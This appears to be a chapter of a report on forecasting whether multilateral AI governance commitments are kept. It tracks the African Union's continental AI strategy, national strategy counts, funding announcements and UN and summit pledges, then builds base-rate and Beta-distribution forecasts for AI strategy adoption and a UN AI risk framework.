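The African Union set no separate deadlines for the tasks in the first phase of its strategy, so they are all due at the end of December 2026. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) calls these near-term targets the decisive test of the strategy, but gives their deadline as 2025, a year too early.

| Task for 2025–2026 | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
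| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI strategies | About 17 of 55 states had one in April 2026 | Far short, if every state counts |
| AI advisory board | Another organisation set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025 | Depends on whether that council counts |
| Forums and workshops | Policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in December 2025 | Met, on a loose reading |
| Raising money | Agreement with Google in February 2026, with no sum attached | Started |
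| Training officials | Course for public officials, announced with the Google agreement | Started |

The advisory board is the hardest of these to judge. The Africa AI Council looks much like one, but it belongs to Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries and other partners. In February 2025, TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Smart Africa would unveil the council's 15 members at a summit in Kigali, which took place that April. The summit endorsed the council, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, but Smart Africa's board formally established it only in November (allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, 2025). The council first met in person after that, in a meeting reported in March 2026 (Wolfenden, *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*,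 2026).

Smart Africa's council launched in November, about seven months late by Smart Africa's timetable but in time for the African Union's. The Union also has a say in the council, because one of its commissioners sits on Smart Africa's board alongside 42 heads of state. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported in mid-January that the council's structure and authority were still unclear. That seems inconsistent with the November launch, although a council can have members before its powers are settled. A forecast question about the Union's advisory board would have to specify whether Smart Africa's council counts.

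Several of the African Union Commission's own tasks have no deadline before the strategy ends in 2030. They include a five-year implementation plan, an expert group on AI and peace, and an inventory of African research centres that work on AI. In April 2025, Future Media News (2025) published a statement that the Union was already supporting governments "through its five-year Implementation Plan". This is weak evidence that the plan was finished, since officials could use the same words about a draft. A published text with an approval date would confirm that it was.

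The Union's earlier AI promises had mixed results. According to Turobov, it proposed a working group in 2019 to study a common African position on AI, and the 2024 strategy's acknowledgements list that group's members. It had also proposed a Pan-African charter on ethical AI in 2018, but OECD's *AI governance in Africa* describes the 2024 strategy as calling for an African charter on trustworthy AI, which looks like the same promise renamed.

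Overlapping plans make it harder to credit any one of them with a result, because a single workshop on farming and AI could easily be reported as an achievement under three of them. APET, a panel of nine experts that advises the African Union, has its own AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft strategy for the East African Community was before ministers in November 2026. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU-AI Continental Strategy*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, includes the number of documents among its criticisms.

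### How many African countries have an AI strategy

The OECD's list of national AI strategies, based on information up to April 2026, includes 17 African countries, or 31% of the African Union's members. Two entries are doubtful because Lesotho also appears among the countries still developing a strategy and Zimbabwe appears twice, with dates of 2023 and 2026. Excluding Lesotho lowers the share to 29%.

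Other counts differ because they use different definitions. News Ghana reported fewer than a dozen "comprehensive" strategies in 2025, while allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) counts more than a dozen countries with national AI policies "of some sort or another".

The starting point is uncertain too. The African Union counted six national strategies when it adopted its plan in July 2024, while CIPIT named five, leaving out Algeria. At most eight of the 11 strategies that separate the African Union's six from the count of 17 less than two years later can be newer than the plan, because the OECD dates Tunisia's to 2022 and Ghana's and Zimbabwe's to 2023. Only five date from 2025, the first year of the plan's first phase.

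The next table shows how quickly countries without a strategy adopted one. It uses the OECD's dates for every country except Algeria. For Algeria it uses 2021, the African Union's date for the country's first strategy, because the OECD's date of 2024 probably refers to a revision.

| Year | Countries without a strategy in January | Adopted their first that year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
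| 2023 | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 2024 | 46 | 3 | 7% |
| 2025 | 43 | 5 | 12% |

The pace rose in 2025, after the African Union's continental strategy, but by only two countries, or one if Lesotho's strategy is unfinished. Such a small change could easily be due to chance or to worldwide interest in AI. But a country can take more than a year to write a strategy, so any effect of the African Union's strategy might only show up in 2026 and 2027.

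Even 12% a year is slow compared with the European Union, where about a third of the remaining governments finished each year after a similar call. It is closer to the worldwide rate for writing cyber security strategies, which was 7% a year.

Some countries' dates depend on which event counts as adoption. The OECD dates Libya's strategy to 2025, but *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the prime minister announced it in June 2026. If June 2026 is the right date, the figure for 2025 falls again.

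Gabon was finalising its draft strategy in November, and the OECD lists Togo, Uganda and South Africa as still developing theirs. If all four finished by 31 December, 21 of the 55 members (38%) would have a strategy, not counting any others that have finished since April. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, November 2026), which maps the whole continent, also describes progress as uneven and says governments still pay too little attention to how much AI policy depends on rules for data.

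### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa seemed likely to join the list this year. Its communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, a step DLA Piper (2026) describes as in line with the African Union's call to member states. The government withdrew the draft 16 days later, after it emerged that at least 10% of the academic sources in its reference list did not exist. An AI system apparently invented them, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026), and the minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted that his department had failed to notice them before publication.

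South Africa's draft would have created several new watchdogs, including a dedicated AI commission. Almost eight months later, on 5 December, *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) reported that South Africa was still at the framework stage.

Few forecasters would have listed invented references as a likely cause of delay, but the case fits the planning fallacy described earlier. It also weakens the assumption that the best-resourced governments will finish first. South Africa has one of the continent's largest administrations and published a policy framework in 2024, but it is not on the OECD's list of adopters, which includes Lesotho, Mauritania and Zambia.

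### What officials from 12 countries reported

Having a strategy is also far from carrying it out. On 10 and 11 March 2026, the OECD brought together officials and experts from 12 African countries in Nairobi, with the French development agency, the British foreign ministry and Kenya's digital ministry. They discussed shared obstacles, then farming, language models and regulation.

Many of the reported problems arose before any service reached the public. In most of the countries, ministries were still working out who was responsible for AI, how to coordinate with one another and how to monitor progress. Governments could often find money for a pilot project but not for maintaining and retraining the system afterwards. Regulators had legal powers over data, telecoms or consumer protection but few staff who could assess the risks of an AI system, and trained people often left for jobs abroad.

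Officials often worried about funding, citing tight budgets, falling foreign aid and competition from more urgent spending, while the benefits of AI may take years to arrive. The fall in aid matters particularly for the African Union's strategy, which relies partly on donors.

In farming, whether an AI strategy produces results can depend on who pays. Farming employs roughly 45% to 60% of the workforce across much of Africa and is one of the African Union's priority sectors for AI. According to the OECD, small farmers are seldom willing or able to pay for AI advice, and they tend to trust it only when it comes through people they already know, such as local agricultural advisers. Phone companies connected much of Africa because customers paid them, but an AI service for small farmers will probably need public money for years.

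Some countries have nevertheless made progress on AI. Egypt's government uses Karnak, an Arabic language model, to process documents and support public services. Nigeria has developed a model that covers its three main languages and Nigerian-accented English. Ghana has a training programme called One Million Coders, though the OECD gives no figure for how many people have completed it. These projects are weak evidence that the continental strategy is having an effect, since Egypt, for example, had a national AI strategy at least three years before the African Union did.

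The workshop findings come from a discussion among officials, and nobody scored the 12 countries or checked what the officials said. The governments that sent people to Nairobi may also be more active on AI than those that did not. If so, the typical member state is further behind than these findings suggest.

National strategies contain some targets that outsiders will be able to check. According to Williams, Kenya plans to lay more than 100,000 km of optical fibre by 2027 and to connect 1,450 sub-counties in the current phase. The first two phases had already connected all 47 counties, so much of this work would probably have continued without an AI strategy. Egypt's second strategy aims for 30,000 AI professionals by 2030, News Ghana reports. Neither deadline has arrived.

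### A $60 billion fund with no known contributors

The largest African AI funding promise came from the Kigali summit of April 2025. The *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* announced that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* repeated the figure. The declaration gave no timetable for raising the money and no formula for dividing the cost among governments, development banks and investors.

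Nine months later the fund had still largely not been set up, according to News Ghana. Nobody had settled how it would work or who would contribute, so apparently no money had been committed. The target is about 300 times the roughly $200 million that African startups had raised for AI in the previous two years, and more than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. One Moroccan official nevertheless took the existence of a cost estimate as a sign of serious intent.

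Other announcements followed, and they are easy to confuse with the fund or add to it by mistake.

| Initiative | Sum | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa AI Fund, from the Kigali summit | $60 billion | Announced; no known contributions by January 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years | Launched in February 2026; aims to bring in other investors' money |
| Initiative backed by the United Arab Emirates | $1 billion | One government behind it |
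| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion, in a wider $50 billion plan | Proposed in November 2026 |

The first figures in each row add up to $81 billion, counting the second row's figure over ten years. Only the $1 billion that Njaaga describes in *UAE commits $1 billion to AI projects in Africa* is backed in full by a named government, and even a firm commitment can take years to turn into spending.

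The second initiative is a joint effort by the African Development Bank and UNDP, the UN's development agency. UNDP (2026) describes its role as "orchestrating" the $1 billion a year, which means preparing projects and matching them with governments and investors. The initiative will begin with five countries, and the plan is to reach 20 by the end of 2027. That is a proper milestone, though "reaching" a country could mean anything from a signed agreement to a funded project.

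The last row is a proposal by Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, reported in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). His call for another large AI fund, 19 months after Kigali, suggests that the first fund had not filled the gap.

### The agreement with Google

On 17 February 2026, the African Union Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. It covers infrastructure, skills, research, startups and policy, and the African Union (2026) presents it as guided by the continental AI strategy. The announcement doesn't mention a sum of money.

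Google announced several activities alongside the agreement, including a course on AI for African public officials, free access to two of its AI products, and an aim to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030. Of these, only the training aim has both a number and a date. Because the aim is Google's own, the target could be missed even if the Commission did everything it agreed to. How hard the target is to reach depends on what Google counts as training, which might be a year's course or an hour online.

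The agreement counts as progress on finding partners in the first phase, but it provides little evidence about whether the African Union can pay for its own share of the work.

### Guidance from ASEAN and UNESCO

The two best-known regional and global guides on AI contain few commitments that a government could fail to meet. ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in February 2024, is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that design or use AI. If a bank in Jakarta ignores it, Indonesia has not broken a commitment. ASEAN later added guidance on generative AI and a *Responsible AI Roadmap* for 2025 to 2030. The roadmap is closer in form to the African Union's plan, but it runs for another four years.

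UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in November 2021, covers many more countries. To help governments apply it, UNESCO developed a readiness assessment, which reviews a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and ends with advice. Completed assessments are easy to count, and UNESCO can raise the number by working with one willing government at a time. But an assessment comes before domestication, and a government can complete one without changing its laws.

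### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but set no starting date for either. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed how the two would work and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, according to IDRC, a Canadian body that funds research in developing countries. The first dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, as Spiniello reports, in the month governments had set.

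These bodies may also help the African Union achieve one of its aims, a bigger role for Africans in global talks on AI. At least three of the panel's members lead AI laboratories at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa. The continental strategy attributes the continent's weak presence partly to the cost of travelling to meetings in rich countries, a problem that meeting in Geneva does not solve. Spiniello warns that a few countries and companies can still control the infrastructure and the agenda even when participation is formally broad.

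The panel is supposed to produce a summary report for the dialogue every year. Its work will be unusually easy to track, because forecasters can check whether each report appears before the meeting. This won't show whether governments change anything in response.

### Summit pledges from Bletchley to Paris

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The hosts announced that South Korea would co-host a smaller virtual summit within six months and that France would hold the next full one a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place in late May 2024, about three weeks late, and the Paris summit in February 2025, about three months late.

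Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, due before the next summit. An expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version a few days before the Seoul summit and the full report shortly before the Paris one. As with the G7's work on generative AI, a small group could write the report.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish their policies for managing severe AI risks by the Paris summit. Most did, but xAI had only a draft and Mistral AI had not published a policy. Companies had promised only to publish a policy, so even a vague one was enough.

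The latest pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, has no deadlines. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A company could decide that testing was not appropriate and still comply. The promise to share alerts is easier to check, but only after an incident becomes public some other way.

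### Where the record thins out

Nine of the promises above are old enough, or have a close enough deadline, to sort by stage of implementation. The table leaves out the European Union's AI plans, the Council of Europe's convention and the G7's commitments, whose results appear earlier.

| Stage | Promises | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions and meetings | Africa AI Council, UN panel, UN dialogue, Seoul summit, Paris summit | All five happened: one on time, three late, one with no date |
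| Funding | Africa AI Fund | No known contributions by January 2026 |
| Domestication | National AI strategies in the African Union | About 31% of members in April 2026 |
| Delivery of outputs | Bletchley science report, companies' safety policies | One on time, one partly met |
| Change in outcomes | None due yet | No record |

The table omits adoption because all of these promises were, by definition, adopted. After adoption, success depends heavily on how many people have to act. Organisers eventually held every meeting and filled every council. Promises that needed money or action by dozens of governments have a much weaker record, and there is no record of outcomes.

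The deadline has passed for six of the nine promises, and two of those six (33%) were fully kept on time. The sample is very small, and it consists of well-known promises, which people are more likely to keep or at least to report on. Three of the four missed promises were for meetings or bodies that were held or set up within about seven months of the deadline, so five of the six would have counted as kept with a later cut-off.

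Data on outcomes are missing partly because the strategies are young, but also because few set a dated target for a change in people's lives. The African Union's planned readiness index and public dashboard could supply some of these data. Without them, the 2027 review will have to rely heavily on governments' reports about themselves.

### A global framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is the newest deadline and one of the most ambitious.

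No government has promised to meet this date. Guterres can propose a timetable, but only member states can adopt a framework. The framework would cover most of the leading AI companies only if the United States and China both accepted oversight.

The UN's recent pace is discouraging. After the Global Digital Compact, it took about 17 months to appoint an advisory panel and nearly 22 months to hold the first dialogue, a two-day meeting. Those tasks were easier because neither required any country to change its policies. Governments would now have to negotiate something more demanding in 12 months. Guterres will not be in office to press them, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

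## Turning the record into forecasts

The follow-through rates found so far range from 0% to 92%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured, who measured it and how far along a promise had to be to count.

| Record | Rate | Measure | Judge | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 promises on AI, 2018 to 2023 | 92% | Compliance score | University of Toronto group | Any action by governments |
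| Digital Agenda for Europe, by May 2014 | 71% | Completion rate | European Commission | Mostly proposals and other early steps |
| Agenda 2063, in 2021 | 51% | Attainment score | Governments and the African Union | Mostly outcomes |
| African Union treaties, five years after adoption | 47% | Share in force | Treaty register | Ratification |
| Multilateral AI promises with a past deadline | 33% | Completion rate | Count from public reports | Institutions and outputs |
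| Agenda 2063, in 2019 | 32% | Attainment score | Governments and the African Union | Mostly outcomes |
| EU governments' AI strategies, June 2019 | 22% | Share on time | European Court of Auditors | Domestication |
| AI Act authorities, August 2025 | 22% at most | Share on time | Future of Life Institute | Domestication |
| The EU's AI promises | 20% | Completion rate | European Court of Auditors | Mixed |
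| Three goals of Agenda 2063, in 2021 | 17% | Completion rate | Calculation from African Union data | Mostly outcomes |
| Geneva targets, a year before the deadline | 0% | Completion rate | Reading of UN agencies' data | Outputs and outcomes |

The 92% and the first 32% for Agenda 2063 could describe the same promise. Suppose a government promises to train 10,000 officials and trains 3,200. Coders who check whether it ran a training programme could give it a full score, while statisticians would give it 32%. The completion rates in the lower half of the table, which run from 0% to 33%, are a better guide to the probability that a government will keep such a promise in full. Neither the 92% nor the 32% is that probability.

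The best starting rate depends on the question. For a task that headquarters officials can finish themselves, such as publishing guidance, 70% is reasonable if the secretariat is strong. For a law or strategy that a particular government must produce by a deadline, the European record suggests 15% to 22%, with the low end coming from the cyber security directive NIS2. An outcome target with a number and a date should start at 20% or less, unless the outcome is already trending towards the target. Compliance scores are the right base rate only for questions about future compliance scores.

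### From a rate to a forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write the resolution criteria, including the date, the threshold and the source that will settle any dispute.
2. Choose two or three reference classes before studying the plan closely. Someone who has already formed an opinion of the plan will tend to pick the class that agrees with it.
3. Weight the classes. The ones that deserve most weight involve similar actors, the same stage of implementation and a decent number of cases.
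4. Adjust for predictors such as administrative capacity or enforcement. The adjustment should usually be small. Even a ministerial meeting before a G20 summit, one of the stronger predictors in the statistical studies, moves a 54% chance only to 65%.
5. Update as milestones fall due.

A hypothetical regional AI plan has 15 milestones over five years. To estimate the share that will be completed, a forecaster might average completion rates from the record, using judgement to set the weights: 60% for the EU's AI promises (20% completed), 30% for the multilateral AI promises (33%) and 10% for the Digital Agenda's actions (71%). The weighted average is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 33 + 0.1 × 71 = 29%, or roughly 30%.

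For the last step, forecasters can use a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape, and they work like counts of earlier successes and failures. If k of the first n milestones are met, the new estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A starting estimate of 30% could be expressed as a Beta(3, 7) distribution, which gives everything known beforehand the same weight as ten past milestones, three of them met. Suppose a plan has 15 milestones, five fall due in the first two years, and three of those are met. The estimate rises to (3 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 40%. The forecaster would then expect four of the remaining ten to be met, for a total of seven. If none of the first five were met, the estimate would fall to 20%, and if all five were, it would rise to 53%.

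The size of a + b is also a judgement, and it strongly affects the estimate. Beta(30, 70) has the same 30% average but ten times the weight, so three successes out of five raise the estimate only to 31%. With Beta(0.3, 0.7), the same results raise it to 55%. A total of ten seems about right for AI plans, because the past cases are informative but none of them is very similar.

The formula also assumes that early milestones are as difficult as later ones, which is often false. Plans tend to start with meetings and new committees, and organisers nearly always manage those in the end. If the three successes were two conferences and an advisory board, they are weak evidence about ten milestones that need laws or budgets. Separate estimates for the two kinds of milestone are better.

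### When one budget pays for everything

If each of ten milestones has an estimated 40% chance of being met, the expected total is four, but the range around that total depends on whether the milestones succeed and fail together. If they are independent, there is a 90% chance that between two and six will be met.

Now suppose all ten milestones depend on one budget, which has a 60% chance of approval. Each milestone has a 60% chance of being met with the money and a 10% chance without it. The average chance is still 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%, and the expected total is still four, although exactly four is one of the less likely results. The chance of a total between two and six drops to about 48%. There is a 30% chance that the plan meets one milestone or none, and a 23% chance that it meets seven or more.

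The general formula for the variance of the total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of milestones, p is the chance of meeting each one, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. In this example ρ is 0.25. The variance therefore rises from 2.4 to 7.8, and the standard deviation, which is its square root, from about 1.5 milestones to 2.8.

Correlation also makes early results less informative. Five milestones that share a budget provide about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 2.5 independent ones. Counting the three early successes out of five as 1.5 out of 2.5 gives an updated estimate of 4.5 / 12.5 = 36% instead of 40%.

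The commitments in most multilateral AI strategies are probably correlated in this way. Donors cut several projects at once, and an election can replace the minister responsible for all of them. The African Union's strategy relies on one body, the Commission, for its implementation plan, its expert group and much of its monitoring. A forecaster who treats the commitments as independent will be too confident about how many will be implemented, even with a good estimate for each.

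### Will most African Union members have an AI strategy by the end of 2030?

The resolution criteria could require that, on 31 December 2030, at least 28 of the African Union's 55 members (a majority) have a national AI strategy or policy that the government has formally adopted and published in full. Drafts, policy frameworks, ethics charters and strategies that the government has withdrawn would not count.

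Forecasters also need to name their source, because published counts of African countries' AI strategies differ widely. For mid-2025, iAfrica (2025) counted nine countries with formal strategies, while Intelpoint's *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies* (2025) counted 16. The Carnegie Endowment's tracker had 12 strategies and three policies, according to The Point. The OECD's list is a sensible first choice because it gives a year for each country. Research ICT Africa's *National AI strategies and policies in Africa map*, which describes each country's current position, could serve as a check.

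The OECD's 17 countries in April 2026 leave 38 without a strategy. At least 11 of those 38 have to adopt one in the 4 years and 8 months to the end of 2030. If a share r of the remaining governments adopts a strategy each year, the chance that any one of them does so within T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

Between 2023 and 2025, African governments without a strategy adopted one at an average rate of 8.6% a year (12 adoptions in 139 country-years). At that rate, each of the 38 governments still without one has a 34% chance of adopting a strategy within 4.67 years. The expected number of new strategies is therefore about 13 (38 × 0.34), for a total of 30. If governments decide independently, the chance of at least 11 new strategies is 81%.

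Other reference classes lead to very different forecasts. One is the adoption of data protection laws, which also required African governments to write rules for a new technology. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* (2024) reports that about 36 of 54 countries had such rules. Cape Verde passed the first of these laws in 2001, so over the next 23 years, an average of just under 5% of the countries still without a law passed one each year.

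| Reference class | Pace a year | Expected total in 2030 | Chance of 28 or more | Weight (judgement) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| African data protection laws since 2001 | 5% | 25 | 12% | 20% |
| Cyber security strategies worldwide | 7% | 28 | 55% | 20% |
| African AI strategies, 2023 to 2025 | 9% | 30 | 81% | 35% |
| African AI strategies, 2025 only | 12% | 34 | 98% | 20% |
| EU governments' AI strategies | 33% | 49 | Over 99% | 5% |

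The weighted average is 66%. The pace of African AI strategies gets the most weight because it involves the same governments and the same kind of document. The pace in 2025 alone gets less because it rests on five adoptions. Data protection laws usually need a vote in parliament and AI strategies don't, so the pace for those laws is probably slower than the pace for AI strategies. The European pace gets little weight because even the weakest EU administration has more staff for this work than many African ones.

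Two problems with the data together justify lowering the forecast by perhaps five points. If Lesotho's strategy is only a draft, 12 new strategies are needed, and the chance in the third row falls from 81% to 74%. Some of the OECD's dates may also be too early. The OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, but according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026), Ghana launched its current one in April 2026. Moving Ghana, Libya and Zimbabwe to 2026 would lower the average pace to just under 8% and the chance in the third row to 68%.

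The average African pace already implies five new strategies by the end of 2027, so the forecast shouldn't go higher just because several governments are close to finishing. Gabon has a reviewed draft, and Togo and Uganda are working on theirs. SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026) reports that South Africa's president set the 90-day limit on 20 November 2026, which makes the deadline 18 February 2027. An action plan might not count as a strategy under these criteria, but even if it does and all four countries finish, that is still fewer than five.

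A better reason to raise the forecast is that regional bodies have begun to push for national AI strategies. *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that COMESA, a trade bloc of mostly eastern and southern African states, has launched consultations on them for all 21 members, beginning with Kenya and Zambia. Both are already on the OECD's list, so the first consultations won't add to the total. This push and the growing attention to AI everywhere are perhaps worth five points, which offsets the five subtracted for doubtful data and leaves the final forecast at about 65%.

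The result depends heavily on the threshold. With the same weights, the chance that two-thirds of members (37) will have a strategy is only about 10%. Requiring each strategy to have a budget would also lower the probability sharply. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored 20 African countries on policy design and delivery. More than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring.

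The count at the end of 2027 will help update the forecast. If the pace continues at 8.6% a year after that, the chance of reaching 28 would be about 38% with a count of 18, 73% with 21, and 95% with 24. A full update would also revise the pace, which would push these probabilities further apart.

### Will UN members agree an AI risk framework by 23 November 2027?

Reports differ on what António Guterres asked governments to do about a multilateral AI framework, which affects the question being forecast. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop one within a year, with independent and credible oversight. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report on the same event, leads with a call to "begin discussions". A day later, Guterres told the Security Council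 that countries should be "working toward" a framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could satisfy the second and third versions by holding a meeting.

The criteria here follow the first version. They require the UN General Assembly to adopt a text by 23 November 2027, by consensus or vote, that sets common measures for managing the risks of advanced AI and provides for independent oversight of them. A resolution that only opens negotiations doesn't count, nor does an agreement among a smaller group of countries. The required text is close to the starting point Guterres suggested, which The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes as agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

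Other large agreements among UN members are a natural reference class.

| Agreement | Call or decision to start | Adopted | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention on cybercrime | December 2019 | December 2024 | 5.0 |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2021 | September 2024 | 3.0 |
| Pandemic agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | 3.4 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | July 2023 | Not yet | Over 3.3 |

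The last row is the closest match because it began with Guterres setting a deadline on AI. In 2023 he asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Xinhua reports that in November 2026 he was still asking them to start the negotiations.

Dividing the three adoptions by the 14.7 years of waiting, as with the African treaties, gives a rate of 0.20 a year and an 18% chance of agreement within one year. That is too high, because it assumes an agreement is as likely to be reached in its first year as in its fourth, and none of the four was agreed in its first year. A Beta(1, 9) prior, which reflects a judgement that about one such agreement in ten is reached within a year, gives an updated estimate of (1 + 0) / (1 + 9 + 4) = 7%.

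A third estimate comes from breaking the task into steps. All four probabilities are judgement, and each assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The General Assembly opens formal negotiations by the middle of 2027 | 30% |
| Negotiators finish a text with common safety measures by November | 25% |
| The text still includes independent oversight | 50% |
| The General Assembly adopts it in time | 80% |

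These probabilities multiply to 3%. The first step is only 30% largely because of a vote held two days after Guterres's call. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected. The resolution would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI, a much weaker commitment than a testing regime, yet only 41% of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

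Weighting the three estimates at 10%, 40% and 50% gives 0.1 × 18% + 0.4 × 7% + 0.5 × 3% ≈ 6%. Independent oversight of AI would probably be harder to negotiate than most of what the first three agreements contain, so the final forecast is one point lower, at 5%.

Some of the remaining uncertainty concerns the new Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as critical for the UN's work on AI. A successor who made the framework a priority could help, but would still need governments to agree. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes governments and companies as divided over the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. China also launched an alternative forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,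 in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

Changing the criteria changes the answer far more than changing the reference class does.

| By 23 November 2027, the General Assembly | Probability (judgement) |
| --- | --- |
| adopts any resolution on AI | 97% |
| opens formal negotiations on a risk framework | 30% |
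| adopts a framework with common measures and independent oversight | 5% |
| does so with both the United States and China in favour | 2% |

The first is nearly certain because the Assembly adopted two AI resolutions in 2024 alone, as Mills reports, and the committee's draft is already on its way. A newspaper could easily describe such a resolution as the framework Guterres asked for, so the criteria have to mention oversight.

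The next UN dialogue on AI governance takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). If no government has circulated a draft framework by the end of the dialogue, the forecast should drop to 1% or 2%. A joint draft from the United States and China would justify raising the forecast to several times its current level.

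### How good are forecasts like these?

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the error is squared, confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The 5% forecast for the UN framework will score 0.0025 if there is no framework and 0.90 if there is one.

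The European record allows a small test of whether base rates would have worked. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors published the figures behind the 22% on-time rate for AI strategies. All 27 EU governments later faced two similar deadlines. About four met the NIS2 deadline in October 2024, and at most six met the August 2025 deadline for naming AI authorities. The table shows how three simple forecasts would have scored if applied to every government.

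| Forecast that each government would be on time | Score for NIS2 | Score for AI authorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22%, the rate for AI strategies | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 50%, a pure guess | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 92%, the G7's compliance score on AI | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The base rate beat guessing both times, while using a compliance score as a probability did much worse than guessing. The test is limited because it covers only one region and two deadlines, and because the reference class was chosen after the results were known. A forecaster with information on each government, such as whether it had a bill in parliament, should have been able to beat 0.13.

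People have a mixed record of forecasting political questions. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolation from past trends was more accurate than the experts. Later tournaments identified a small group of "superforecasters" who do consistently better than most people.

AI systems now compete with superforecasters. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the two on questions from prediction markets and from regularly updated data such as prices and conflict counts. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best AI model it had tested, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. Lower scores are better. The institute projected that AI would catch up in about November 2026,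 but models have improved a great deal since the projection, so AI may well have caught up by now.

These scores don't transfer directly to forecasts about AI strategies. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus host questions about AI laws and treaties, but an overall score mixes them with elections, share prices and much else. Many questions on such tests resolve within weeks or months, so forecasters get far more feedback on them than anyone has had on five-year plans. Few multilateral AI deadlines have passed, so even a score based only on them would depend heavily on luck. With ten questions, giving a 90% chance to one outcome that doesn't happen adds 0.08 to the average, as much as the superforecasters' whole score.

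A more practical use of an AI forecaster is to check 55 governments' websites every week for new strategies. Few people would do this, so the forecaster can update the count sooner.

### Does AI move too fast for old base rates?

Much of the evidence behind these forecasts predates modern AI, and plans for roads, phones and trade may be a poor guide to a technology that changes every month. Generative AI, for example, made the EU's €20 billion investment target obsolete and sharply sped up the spread of AI among European firms. Forecasts of AI investment or adoption that relied on older trends would have failed.

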